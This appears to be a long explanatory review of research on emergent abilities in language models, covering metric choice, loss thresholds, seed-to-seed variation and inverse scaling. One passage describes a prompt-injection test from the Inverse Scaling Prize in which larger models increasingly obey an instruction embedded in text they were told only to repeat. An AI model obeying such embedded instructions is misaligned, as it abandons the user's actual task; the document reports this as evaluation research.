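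The forecaster also has to choose the continuous metric in advance. Schaeffer and colleagues worked with tasks on which others had already found jumps, and scoring a sum digit by digit is an obvious choice. Barak points out that people often don't know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved it. He argues that even if developers could forecast their next model's loss exactly, they might not know which tasks it would solve that were beyond a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

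## Abrupt gains that remain under continuous metrics

In some experiments, abrupt gains remain even when researchers use a continuous metric and enough questions, so scoring alone does not explain them. The best-known case comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, which compares models at equal training loss instead of equal size.

### A threshold in training loss

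Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, for 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 data sets, six in each language. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on at most 500 billion tokens.

Models of different sizes fell on the same curve when their scores were plotted against loss. On eight data sets, including trivia questions and a reading comprehension test called RACE, scores improved from the start. The other four were the MMLU exams, a similar set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, the mathematical word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on all four.

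To test whether the abrupt gains came from the choice of metric, the team rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the right answer and by the Brier score. The threshold remained under both. The Brier score improved before loss fell to 2.2, but only towards 0.75, the score for random guessing.

A shortage of questions can't explain the flat stretch on MMLU either. The test has 14,042 questions, so a guessing model's score typically varies by only about 0.4 percentage points. A one-point improvement would probably have been visible.

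What survives is a sharp start, not a jump, because scores climbed gradually once loss had passed the threshold. Du and colleagues write the score above chance as

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η (eta) is the threshold and f rises as L falls. They redefine an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. This covers cases that are awkward for a definition based on size. Meta's LLaMA-13B, for example, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text. But loss depends on the text and the tokenizer, as the paper acknowledges, so 2.2 is a threshold for these models only.

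The four tasks with the same threshold also provide less evidence than four independent tasks would, because two of them closely resemble the other two. The word problems were scored only by exact match after a chain of written steps, and the metric argument is strongest for that kind of scoring. The result under continuous metrics therefore rests on multiple-choice exams in two languages.

### Knowing the answer and choosing the letter

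Multiple-choice exams may require a model to name the letter next to the answer, which is a separate skill from knowing the answer. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, isolated this skill with questions that contained their own answers, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Every model they tested could write the colour, but some did badly when they had to pick its letter from four options.

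Models can acquire this skill late. *OLMoE* (2024), a report on a small open model, found that scores on the lettered version of MMLU began to rise only after about 1 trillion training tokens. Evaluators can instead compare the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, supports this format for smaller models that have only been pretrained.

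The threshold on MMLU may therefore be where models learned to answer by letter. That would still be a real change in the model, but its knowledge of law or chemistry could have grown gradually before then. Two of Du and colleagues' results count against this explanation. Performance on RACE, which has a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start, though they attribute this to RACE being easier. The word problems had the same threshold as MMLU even though they don't use answer letters. Retesting the same checkpoints on the text of the answers instead of the letters would check this more directly.

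### Wei and Barak on smooth metrics

Wei accepted that some tasks have smooth metrics. He said such a metric would be "very significant" if people could use it to predict the score they care about, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. His team had seen cross-entropy improve in small models and still could not predict when scores would rise.

A smooth metric can hide a late change in the ability that a test is meant to measure. One reason is that loss on the right answer can fall without the model getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives each of four letters a probability of 0.05 and spreads the rest over irrelevant tokens, while a larger one gives each letter 0.25. The loss on the right letter falls from 3.0 to 1.4, but both models are guessing. Du and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier study by Xia and colleagues,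 which found that the perplexity of right answers improved smoothly on almost all the BIG-bench tasks it examined. The perplexity of wrong answers had been falling too, and the two diverged only near the end of training.

Wei also argues that not every task becomes smooth under a continuous metric. When models converted text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, cross-entropy had a large kink that broke the earlier trend. On a modified arithmetic task, cross-entropy was only slightly smoother than the usual score. He leaves open whether researchers could forecast a large model's loss on a task and convert that loss into a score, which others have since tried.

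In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Barak accepts that many abrupt curves become smooth under another metric but denies that all emergent abilities are therefore a mirage. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a model to get a series of steps right, and one mistake can make all the later steps wrong.

If a model's chance of getting each step of a 50-step proof right rises from 95 to 99 per cent, its chance of completing the proof rises from 8 to 60 per cent. The ability to finish proofs therefore appears over a short range, even though accuracy on each step improves smoothly. The all-or-nothing standard is part of the task, since a proof with a false step proves nothing. The calculation assumes that the model cannot notice and repair its mistakes. A model that checks its work could succeed more often, and its success rate might rise less steeply.

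### Sharp drops in the loss of small transformers

Under Barak's argument, each step can still improve smoothly. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, found cases where even the average loss per token changed suddenly. They trained small transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms, such as adding binary numbers and finding the shortest path through a network. For each computing budget, they tried different model sizes, batch sizes and learning rates and kept the run with the lowest loss. They measured loss only on the answer, and no model saw its training data more than once.

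On six of the ten tasks, loss barely improved over a wide range of computing budgets and then dropped quickly. For addition, it stayed roughly constant and then fell almost to zero. This challenges the metric argument more directly than a jump in accuracy does, because the argument assumes that loss falls smoothly. The plateau also depended on difficulty. In one task, where the model had to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest sum, loss did not plateau for lists of 8 numbers but did for longer ones.

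Naidu and colleagues then looked for progress inside the networks by training simple classifiers to read intermediate results, such as the carried digit in a sum, from the networks' internal activity. The networks represented some of these results before the loss dropped. When the researchers erased the carried digit from the activity of a network that had mastered 16-bit addition, its loss rose from less than a billionth to 0.03, while erasing a random direction in the activity made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that partial results do little to lower the loss until the network has all the parts it needs.

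Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found a measure that rises gradually through such a plateau. In their main task, a model adds each pair of neighbouring numbers in a list of 16, modulo 17. Between training steps 50 and 150, a one-layer transformer's loss hardly moved, but the share of its attention on the right positions grew noticeably. Multiplying the attention on those positions by ten shortened the plateau, and reducing that attention lengthened it. A new network given the finished attention pattern from the start learned the rest without a significant plateau.

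These results support the reply that a finer metric may yet be found for any jump. But this is a different claim from the metric argument, which was that performance improves smoothly under a fairer score. The measures in these experiments show that something inside the network improves while its performance stays the same. Like the progress measures for grokking, they depend on knowing the algorithm or the correct attention pattern. Gopalani and Hu found some of the other signs of the plateau, such as repetitive output, early in the pretraining of the language models Pythia and OLMo, but this does not show whether their attention measure would work in those models.

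A third experiment provides weaker evidence. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time. The loss curve was smooth, but several statistics of the generated text changed together around passes 230 to 250 through the data. For example, the average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. Hong and Hong argue that the scoring method can't explain these changes because the measures are continuous. However, they generated text mainly by taking the most probable character each time, and they counted a word as correct only if it appeared in the training text. Both choices impose thresholds before any statistic is calculated, so a small shift in probabilities could produce a sudden change in the output.

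Naidu and colleagues' results in small models refute the claim that every abrupt gain comes from scoring. They can't establish how often sudden learning explains the jumps in large language models, because a network trained only on addition has nothing else to learn, and the parts of an algorithm depend on one another more strictly than the parts of most language tasks. Baherwani and colleagues' work on the Pythia models shows that sudden changes also occur in ordinary language models, though only for elementary skills.

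### Thresholds as a basis for forecasts

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of invented people into ordinary web text and trained models with the Pythia architecture, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For a given mixture, small models remembered almost none of the biographies, while models above a certain size remembered most of them. More training barely helped models below that size. A 70-million-parameter model whose data was one-fifth biographies still recalled almost nothing after seeing each one about 3,000 times. The sharp transitions also appeared in validation loss, the loss on text held back from training.

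Gu and colleagues explain this by competition for limited capacity. Suppose a model of capacity M has a loss on web text of C + A × M^(−α). One more unit of capacity then lowers that loss by αA × M^(−(α+1)). Spending the unit on a fact instead lowers the overall loss in proportion to how often the fact occurs. A model that minimises its overall loss therefore stores the fact only if its frequency exceeds a threshold:

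threshold frequency ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

The team estimated from the loss curve for web text that α was 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. The measured exponent was 1.152, so doubling a model's size lowered the threshold frequency by a factor of 2.2, close to the predicted 2.4. Among published Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the minimum popularity at which a model reliably recalled a fact also fell roughly as a power law with size, although the slope differed between families.

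The forecast works because it uses the loss curve and the frequency of the facts instead of extrapolating the flat score. It also needs at least one observed threshold to fix the constant. Facts are an easy case because researchers can count how often they occur. Gu and colleagues expect thresholds to be less visible in mixed material such as Wikipedia, where some items are harder to learn than others.

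The threshold that Du and colleagues found could serve a similar purpose. Suppose a family of models follows Hoffmann's formula, trains on 20 tokens per parameter and starts to improve on a test at a loss of 2.2. Under the formula, the models reach that loss at about 6.3 billion parameters. If the threshold is uncertain by ±0.05, the range is 4.6 to 8.8 billion, which is narrow enough for planning. But the threshold must first be observed in a model trained on comparable data. If every existing model is still at chance on a test, the developer has no threshold to put into the formula. Du and colleagues add that further scaling may not bring any new thresholds.

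### How much the metric argument explains

Nearly all the BIG-bench abilities on Wei's list were scored by exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, so the metric argument could apply to them. But confirming it for a particular ability requires rescoring the same outputs with a continuous metric and finding a smooth curve. Schaeffer and colleagues did this only for two arithmetic tasks and a few LaMDA tasks.

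Even those results are disputed. Du and colleagues suspect that the Brier scores for LaMDA were divided by the number of options, so random guessing would score 0.25 on a question with two options and 0.16 on one with five. If so, only the largest model beat chance on the four tasks. Berti and colleagues object that the arithmetic results from larger tests look smooth partly because the vertical axis is logarithmic, which makes a rise from under 10 to nearly 100 per cent look modest.

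The evidence against abrupt gains has a similar weakness. Berti and colleagues also describe a study by Sun and Wang (2025) that found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks in two sets of public models (1,186 and 4,569 models). Those models differed in training data and post-training. If model families had thresholds at different sizes, pooling them would produce a gradual curve, as averaging over seeds does.

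This evidence is not enough to reliably estimate what percentage of abrupt gains are due to the choice of metric. The metric probably explains much of the steepness on tasks that require long exact answers, which include the best-known examples, though GPT-3's addition scores rose faster than a steadily falling loss would predict. It does not explain gains on tasks where even the probability of the right answer stays at chance before rising, sudden drops in the loss on narrow skills, or results across seeds that are bimodal even when scored by loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats it as an open question which of these transitions reflect a real change in the model's internal mechanisms.

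## Models with equal loss and different abilities

When Du and colleagues plotted test scores against training loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. Other abilities may still differ between models with equal loss, because loss is an average and a model can reach the same average in many ways. To check, researchers have trained the same model many times and compared the copies' skills.

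### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model pretrained by Google, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. On new examples from the same source, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93 per cent of the examples.

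The researchers then used a harder test called HANS, which detects models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. This fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On swaps of this kind, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Results were more consistent on some other constructions. On passive sentences, for example, no copy scored above 4 per cent.

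McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions are equally good on the training task, so chance decides which one a run finds. A follow-up by Juneja and colleagues supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports their finding that the copies that used grammar and those that used the shortcut lay in separate basins, regions of low loss separated by higher loss.

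*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. This differs from the familiar problem of misleading training data, where the data rewards a shortcut and every model trained on it should have the same defect. If the defect varies with the random seed, the data did not determine whether a model would have it.

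In one example, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, with different random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs gave almost no indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

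All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT shared the same pretrained weights, and they had expected even more variation if someone repeated the pretraining as well. To test the effect of pretraining, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times. The pretraining seed systematically affected results on most of the harder tests. Ordinary accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy on HANS, but about 0.4 with accuracy on a test with misspelt words. On a task that involved working out whom a pronoun referred to, all the models scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent, but some relied far more than others on stereotypes about which professions are male or female.

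### Equal pretraining loss

These experiments compared models with equal accuracy on one task, whereas in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) compared models with equal pretraining loss. They generated artificial text from rules they had written, so they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. For one set of grammatical rules, this minimum was 3.196, and two transformers with 235 million parameters reached 3.204 and 3.206. The first was trained normally, while the second had an additional training objective meant to make its internal representations less useful.

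To compare the two, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read a grammatical property from each network's internal activity. It was right 89.9 per cent of the time for the first network and 83.1 per cent for the second. Larger networks also did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points depending on the text. Training longer helped even after the loss had stopped falling.

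Both networks are so close to the lowest possible loss that they must make nearly identical predictions on typical text. But they represent the text differently internally, which matters when someone builds on those representations, as in fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues explain the difference by flatness. A solution is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. The randomness of training keeps moving the parameters after the loss has levelled off, and the researchers proved that under idealised conditions this drift leads towards flatter solutions. Their measure of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, was more than twice as high for the sabotaged network.

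No one could afford to train a model on real text to its lowest possible loss, so the experiment differs from how models are trained in practice. But *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports a related effect in ordinary training. Its models included three versions of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that differed only in weight decay, the penalty on large parameters. The version with the lowest pretraining loss, 2.609, did noticeably worse on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning than the versions with losses of 2.621 and 2.706. A developer who always keeps the run with the lowest loss may therefore discard the one that would have produced the best model after fine-tuning.

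### Two clusters of runs

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, by Zhao, Qin and colleagues, connects variation between seeds with abrupt gains. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on either counting or addition. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and has to count from one to the other. The researchers trained models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. For addition, they trained models on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40. At each model size, they used 250 seeds for counting and 200 for addition.

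All the runs had learned to add numbers of the lengths used in training, but on longer additions the runs at many sizes fell into two clusters, one mostly succeeding and the other mostly failing. The smallest models all failed. Successful runs first appeared when the network had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, already in a separate cluster from the failures. Zhao and colleagues call this point the minimum capacity for the task. Success became the most common result only at larger sizes.

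Exact-match scoring could have created the two clusters by itself, so the researchers rescored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which is a continuous metric. The addition results still formed two clusters. In the counting task, the cluster of failures was more spread out but still visible.

Pretraining a large language model 80 times would have been too expensive. Instead, the team took public models from the Qwen2.5 family, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and continued training the whole network on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. For the model with half a billion parameters, they did this with 80 seeds for each mixture:

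- With 5 per cent MMLU questions in the mixture, most runs scored close to zero on the MMLU test.
- With 10 per cent, the runs split into a cluster near zero and a cluster at 25 per cent or above.
- With more than 20 per cent, all the runs scored around 25 per cent or higher.

On the 10 per cent mixture, where the smaller model's runs had split, the model with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25 per cent or higher in every run. Its runs split in the same way when the share of MMLU questions was much lower.

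The two clusters also appeared in the loss on the right answers, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). Training loss across the same 80 seeds formed one smooth, nearly symmetrical cluster, so it gave no sign of the split.

The split in MMLU scores mainly reflects whether models can answer in the required format, the skill that Wiegreffe and colleagues separated from knowledge. Guessing scores 25 per cent, so a model that scores near zero is failing to give a valid letter. Some models in the upper cluster gave valid letters but were still guessing.

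In a third experiment, the researchers trained every model from scratch, with 80 seeds, to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule is to move the main verb's "does" to the front, and an incorrect one is to move the first auxiliary, "doesn't". The questions in the training data fitted both rules. With three layers, the runs clustered around 70 per cent accuracy, which means they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100 per cent and some scored 0, so the larger models applied a rule more consistently, but which rule they applied depended on the seed.

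### How a rising chance produces a jump

If each training run either learns a skill or doesn't, a gradual rise in the chance of success can look like a sudden gain. For example, if a failed run scores 2 per cent on a test and a successful one scores 90, the score can jump from 2 to 90 per cent when model size doubles, even if each doubling raises the chance of success by only 20 percentage points.

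| Relative size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Scores in one possible series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| 2 | 30% | 28% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 46% | 2% |
| 8 | 70% | 64% | 90% |
| 16 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The average rises in equal steps, but a developer who trains one model at each size sees only a series like the last column. The jump there between sizes 4 and 8 is due to chance. With these probabilities, 57 per cent of such series would contain a single clean jump at some size. In another 41 per cent, the ability would appear, disappear at a larger size and usually return.

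In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment, the most common score jumped at a particular model size, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where the task first became learnable. Depending on the random seed, scores could rise in nearly a straight line across model sizes or jump suddenly.

On this account, a jump can be real, contrary to the metric argument. The smaller model in the series did not learn the skill, and the larger one did. But another run of the smaller model might have learned it, which conflicts with the idea of a critical size. An ability that counts as emergent because the small models tested lack it may only be rare among small models. How many published jumps arose this way is unknown, because almost all of them come from a single run at each size.

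### The perplexity-capability correspondence

Other researchers have found that loss is a good guide to ability as long as the training data stays the same. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the right answers to test questions, and fitted the relationship with a shifted power law:

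test loss = K × (general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on the two kinds of text, and K and κ (kappa) are fitted constants. The team then changed one feature of training at a time to see whether the models moved to a different curve. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer had little effect, and changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings had almost none.

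Even switching from Llama to Mamba, a very different architecture, made little difference. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba carries forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention. The table compares four of the team's models, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. C4 is general web text, and FineWeb-Edu is web text selected for its educational content.

| Model | Training data | Loss on general text | Loss on MMLU answers | Average loss on five tests |
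|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 417 million parameters | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| Mamba, 421 million | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| Llama, 417 million | C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| Mamba, 421 million | C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 | 4.75 |

The two Llama models had the same average loss on general text, but the one trained on educational pages (FineWeb-Edu) had a much lower loss on the tests, mostly because of MMLU. The one trained on C4 was slightly better at HellaSwag, a test of choosing how an everyday description continues. Llama and Mamba models trained on the same data were much closer to each other, but they didn't match on every test. The two models trained on FineWeb-Edu both had a loss of 2.90 on held-out text from that dataset, but on one set of school science questions Mamba's loss was 5.27 and Llama's was 5.73.

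Lourie and colleagues named this relationship the perplexity-capability correspondence. It means that models pretrained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same perplexity, even if nobody can predict what those capabilities are. If this holds, a developer could choose the architecture that reaches a given loss with the least compute, without forecasting any particular ability. The team checked the assumption on two versions of the transformer that normalise their internal signals at different points. On several tests, both versions showed the same trend in accuracy as loss changed.

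*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several strategies for getting more out of a limited supply of training text, using models of different sizes. When it plotted average accuracy on five tests against validation loss, all the runs fell on one curve. For harder tests, where small models do little better than chance, it plotted loss on the right answer instead of accuracy and again found a single curve.

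Training loss corresponds less closely to ability in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and are now standard among leading systems. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found that of two models with identical training loss, the one that did more computation per token was better at reasoning. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) reports that loss predicted the error rate on most types of task whatever share of the parameters was in use, but that on some tasks, models using a smaller share did worse than their loss would suggest. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not include mixture-of-experts models in their comparison. They mention another exception from earlier work, in which gradually adding layers to a network during training changed how its loss translated into accuracy.

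### Averages, unfamiliar inputs and thresholds

Much of the apparent conflict between predictable loss and unpredictable abilities comes from comparing averages with single skills. Suppose a test draws equally on 100 independent skills, and each run has an even chance of learning each one. A typical run learns between 45 and 55 skills, so most runs get similar scores. Yet two runs typically differ on about half of the skills.

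The ten-seed Pythia models show a similar pattern. *PolyPythias* (2025), which introduced them, found that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. But when Baherwani and colleagues examined individual skills, they found that the seed affected when a model learned a skill and, at small sizes, whether the model learned it at all.

Loss is also too coarse to reveal a single rare skill. Two runs whose losses differ by 0.01 nats would look like the same point on most graphs, but that difference could come from about 200 skills that each affect one token in 100,000.

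A second difference is whether the test resembles the training data. Low loss ensures good predictions only on the kind of data the model trained on. None of Zhao's counting models saw a sequence of more than 30 numbers in training, so their training loss did not depend on what they would do with 60. BERT on HANS and ResNet-50 on pixelated photographs were also tested on inputs unlike their training data. But unfamiliar inputs cannot explain the split on MMLU, because the training mixture contained MMLU questions.

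That split seems to depend on how close the model was to a threshold. With 5 per cent MMLU questions, nearly all the runs failed, and with more than 20 per cent they all succeeded. Between those levels, the outcome depended on the seed. Lourie and colleagues' check could easily have missed such a region, because they needed tests on which small models already did better than chance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues included tests too hard for their models. One of their Mamba models never beat chance on the harder science questions, although the formula described its loss on the right answers well. But as Du and colleagues pointed out, that loss can fall without the model getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

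The correspondence is well supported for average performance on fairly ordinary tests, among conventional models trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues go further when they write that a model with a better scaling law obtains "any capability" at lower cost. Their evidence does not cover skills that only some runs learn, and they cite Zhao's work as showing that better metrics do not remove all the irregularity in test scores. A direct test would be to pretrain the same model many times, at a size where it is just beginning to learn several known skills, and compare each run's overall loss with its loss on each skill. The ten-seed Pythia models come closest so far, but they have at most 410 million parameters.

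### When a model is trained only once

It is unclear how much of this applies to the largest models. Zhao's largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and its runs shared most of their pretrained weights. Sharing weights could understate the variation, since full pretraining runs would have more opportunities to diverge. The setup could also exaggerate the variation, because wiping two layers and then supplying few MMLU questions creates a shortage that ordinary pretraining might not. Post-training would probably fix a failure as simple as not giving a valid letter, but the weight-decay experiment shows that fine-tuning can also expose differences that were not visible in the pretraining loss.

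A developer who can afford only one full-size run cannot tell whether a new ability came from the larger scale or from luck. The problem is worse for forecasts that treat an ability as out of reach because a single small model lacks it. If one run in ten produces the ability at that size, it takes 22 runs to have a 90 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

Lourie and colleagues estimate that one training run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million. Those 64 runs would have a 96 per cent chance of revealing a skill that one run in 20 learns. They would also show how often the skill appears, and repeating them at several model sizes would show how quickly that frequency rises. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend forecasting both the probability that a larger model learns the skill and how well it will perform if it does. This method cannot detect skills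 that need more capacity than the small models have.

In Zhao's addition and MMLU experiments, larger models learned the skill more reliably. If that holds for frontier models, the seed will matter little for skills that much smaller models already learn every time. It will matter most for skills that models have only just become large enough to learn, which are also the ones a developer knows least about. A model retrained with the same data and settings but a new seed therefore needs its own safety tests, even if its loss is the same.

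## Abilities that worsen, recover or vanish as models grow

On some tasks, models with lower training loss do worse. A better average therefore doesn't guarantee that every ability has improved, or even stayed the same. Researchers distinguish four patterns:

- In inverse scaling, the score falls as models grow, so the smallest model does best.
- In U-shaped scaling, the score falls and then recovers, so medium-sized models do worst.
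- In inverted-U scaling, the score rises and then falls, so medium-sized models do best.
- In transient scaling, a model gains an ability during training and loses it as the same run continues.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest, described in *Inverse Scaling*, to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. Entrants submitted at least 300 test examples, an argument for the task's importance, and results from OpenAI's GPT-3 models. To rule out quirks of GPT-3, the organisers repeated the tests on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. Because an entrant could create inverse scaling by marking right answers as wrong, they also had people answer a sample of the questions in each winning task. These people agreed with the official answers at least 98 per cent of the time.

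Of the 99 entries, 11 won third prizes of $5,000. Nobody won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, mainly because the entries did not show convincingly enough that failure would have serious consequences in practice. The results establish that inverse scaling occurs in several developers' models, but not how common it is, because entrants looked for tasks that show it.

The organisers proposed four causes. One is a strong prior, meaning that the model tends to repeat memorised text instead of following the instructions in the prompt. In the Memo Trap task, for example, the model is instructed to write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". In ordinary text the next word is nearly always "fonder", so a model that predicts text better gives "fonder" a higher probability, which is wrong here. In most model families, accuracy on this task fell steadily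 as the models got larger.

Another proposed cause is that models imitate human errors. One example is modus tollens, the form of argument in which "If John has a pet, he has a dog" and "John has no dog" together imply that John has no pet. People often get such arguments wrong, and larger models may have learned the error from human writing. In a test of such arguments, small models nearly always accepted the conclusion, while most large ones rejected it. But the right answer to every question was "Yes", so a general shift towards answering "No" would have produced the same result.

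A third cause is a distractor task, which is easier than the real task but resembles it. In one question, a model must choose whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon. Small models answer at random, while larger ones can identify a beagle as a dog but don't account for the "not", so they wrongly choose "dog".

The last cause is a set of worked examples that are correct but misleading. In the hindsight neglect task, the model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. In one question, David has a 94 per cent chance of losing $50 and a 6 per cent chance of winning $5. His expected loss is 0.94 × 50 − 0.06 × 5 = $46.70, so the bet was a bad decision even though he happens to win. The prompt gives ten examples before this question, and in all of them good bets won and bad bets lost. A model can therefore match all ten by using only the outcome, but this method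 gives the wrong answer for David. Small models scored near chance on the task, and larger ones scored below it.

Performance on prompt injection, one of the winning tasks, followed an inverted U. The model must repeat or capitalise some sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. One sentence contains an instruction to do something else, such as list the seven dwarfs. Loss on the correct continuation fell until training compute reached about 10^21 operations, then rose in every model family. Models probably first learned to follow the pattern of the examples, then became good enough at following instructions to obey the wrong one. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this reversal because the measure was loss, although loss also rises when a model merely becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

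### Reversals in larger models

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested whether the declines would continue in models trained with more computation. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, they gave the 11 winning tasks to four sizes of Google's PaLM, the largest of which was trained with about four and a half times as much computation as any model in the contest. Performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, kept falling on four, and improved throughout on one.

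Even after performance recovered, the largest model often did no better than the smallest. PaLM's best result on the negated questions, such as the one about the beagle, was close to chance. With only four model sizes, the evidence for each recovery comes from one or two models.

The clearest reversal was on the hindsight neglect task. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, OpenAI's next model, but GPT-4 scored 100 per cent. OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller models, but extending the accuracy trend on this task would have predicted a further fall. McKenzie and colleagues are unsure whether GPT-4 belongs on the same curve as its predecessors, because it may differ from them in more than size. PaLM's recovery on the same task is better evidence that scale can reverse the trend, because all the PaLM models belong to one family.

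In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) later tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on nine of the tasks. All three are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The table combines the three sets of results.

| Task | PaLM | GPT-4 | Reasoning models of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging bets (hindsight neglect) | U-shaped | 100% | Mostly near-perfect |
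| Algebra after examples that repeat one answer | Improves with size | Nearly perfect | Mostly near-perfect |
| Modus tollens | U-shaped | Nearly perfect | Above 98% |
| Choosing which new fact would help | Inverse | Good | Longer reasoning makes no difference |
| Breaking a repeated pattern | Inverse | Mixed | Longer reasoning helps Claude |
| Using a symbol with a new meaning | Inverse | No result | Longer reasoning helps Claude |
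| Negated questions | U-shaped | No result | Longer reasoning makes no difference |
| Repeating a sentence without fixing its errors | U-shaped | No result | Longer reasoning helps |
| Changing a famous quotation (Memo Trap) | U-shaped | Below chance | Reasoning helps o3 and o4-mini but hurts Claude |
| Rounding to significant figures | U-shaped | No result | No result |
| Prompt injection | Inverse | No result | No result |

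Three of the old failures, on hindsight neglect, modus tollens and repetitive algebra, no longer occur. The failure on Memo Trap lasted longest. GPT-4 did worse on that task than every GPT-3 model, even though PaLM had shown a slight recovery. The 2025 tests varied how long each model reasoned, not its size, so they can't show whether a smaller model from the same family would have done better.

### How a new skill can lower a score

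Wei and colleagues suggest that distractor tasks explain the U-shapes. Small models can do neither the distractor nor the true task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models can do the true task. They did not test this explanation, but simple arithmetic shows that it would work. Suppose that each question has two options, that a model can do the distractor task on a share d of the questions, and that it can do the true task on a share t. It is right when it can do the true task, wrong when it can do only the distractor, and guesses otherwise. If the two skills are independent,

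accuracy = t + (1 − t) × (1 − d) / 2

| Relative size | Distractor skill (d) | True skill (t) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 95% | 95% |

The score falls by more than two-thirds before it recovers, although neither skill declines. The fall can be a sign of progress, because a model has to know that a beagle is a dog before it can make use of the word "not".

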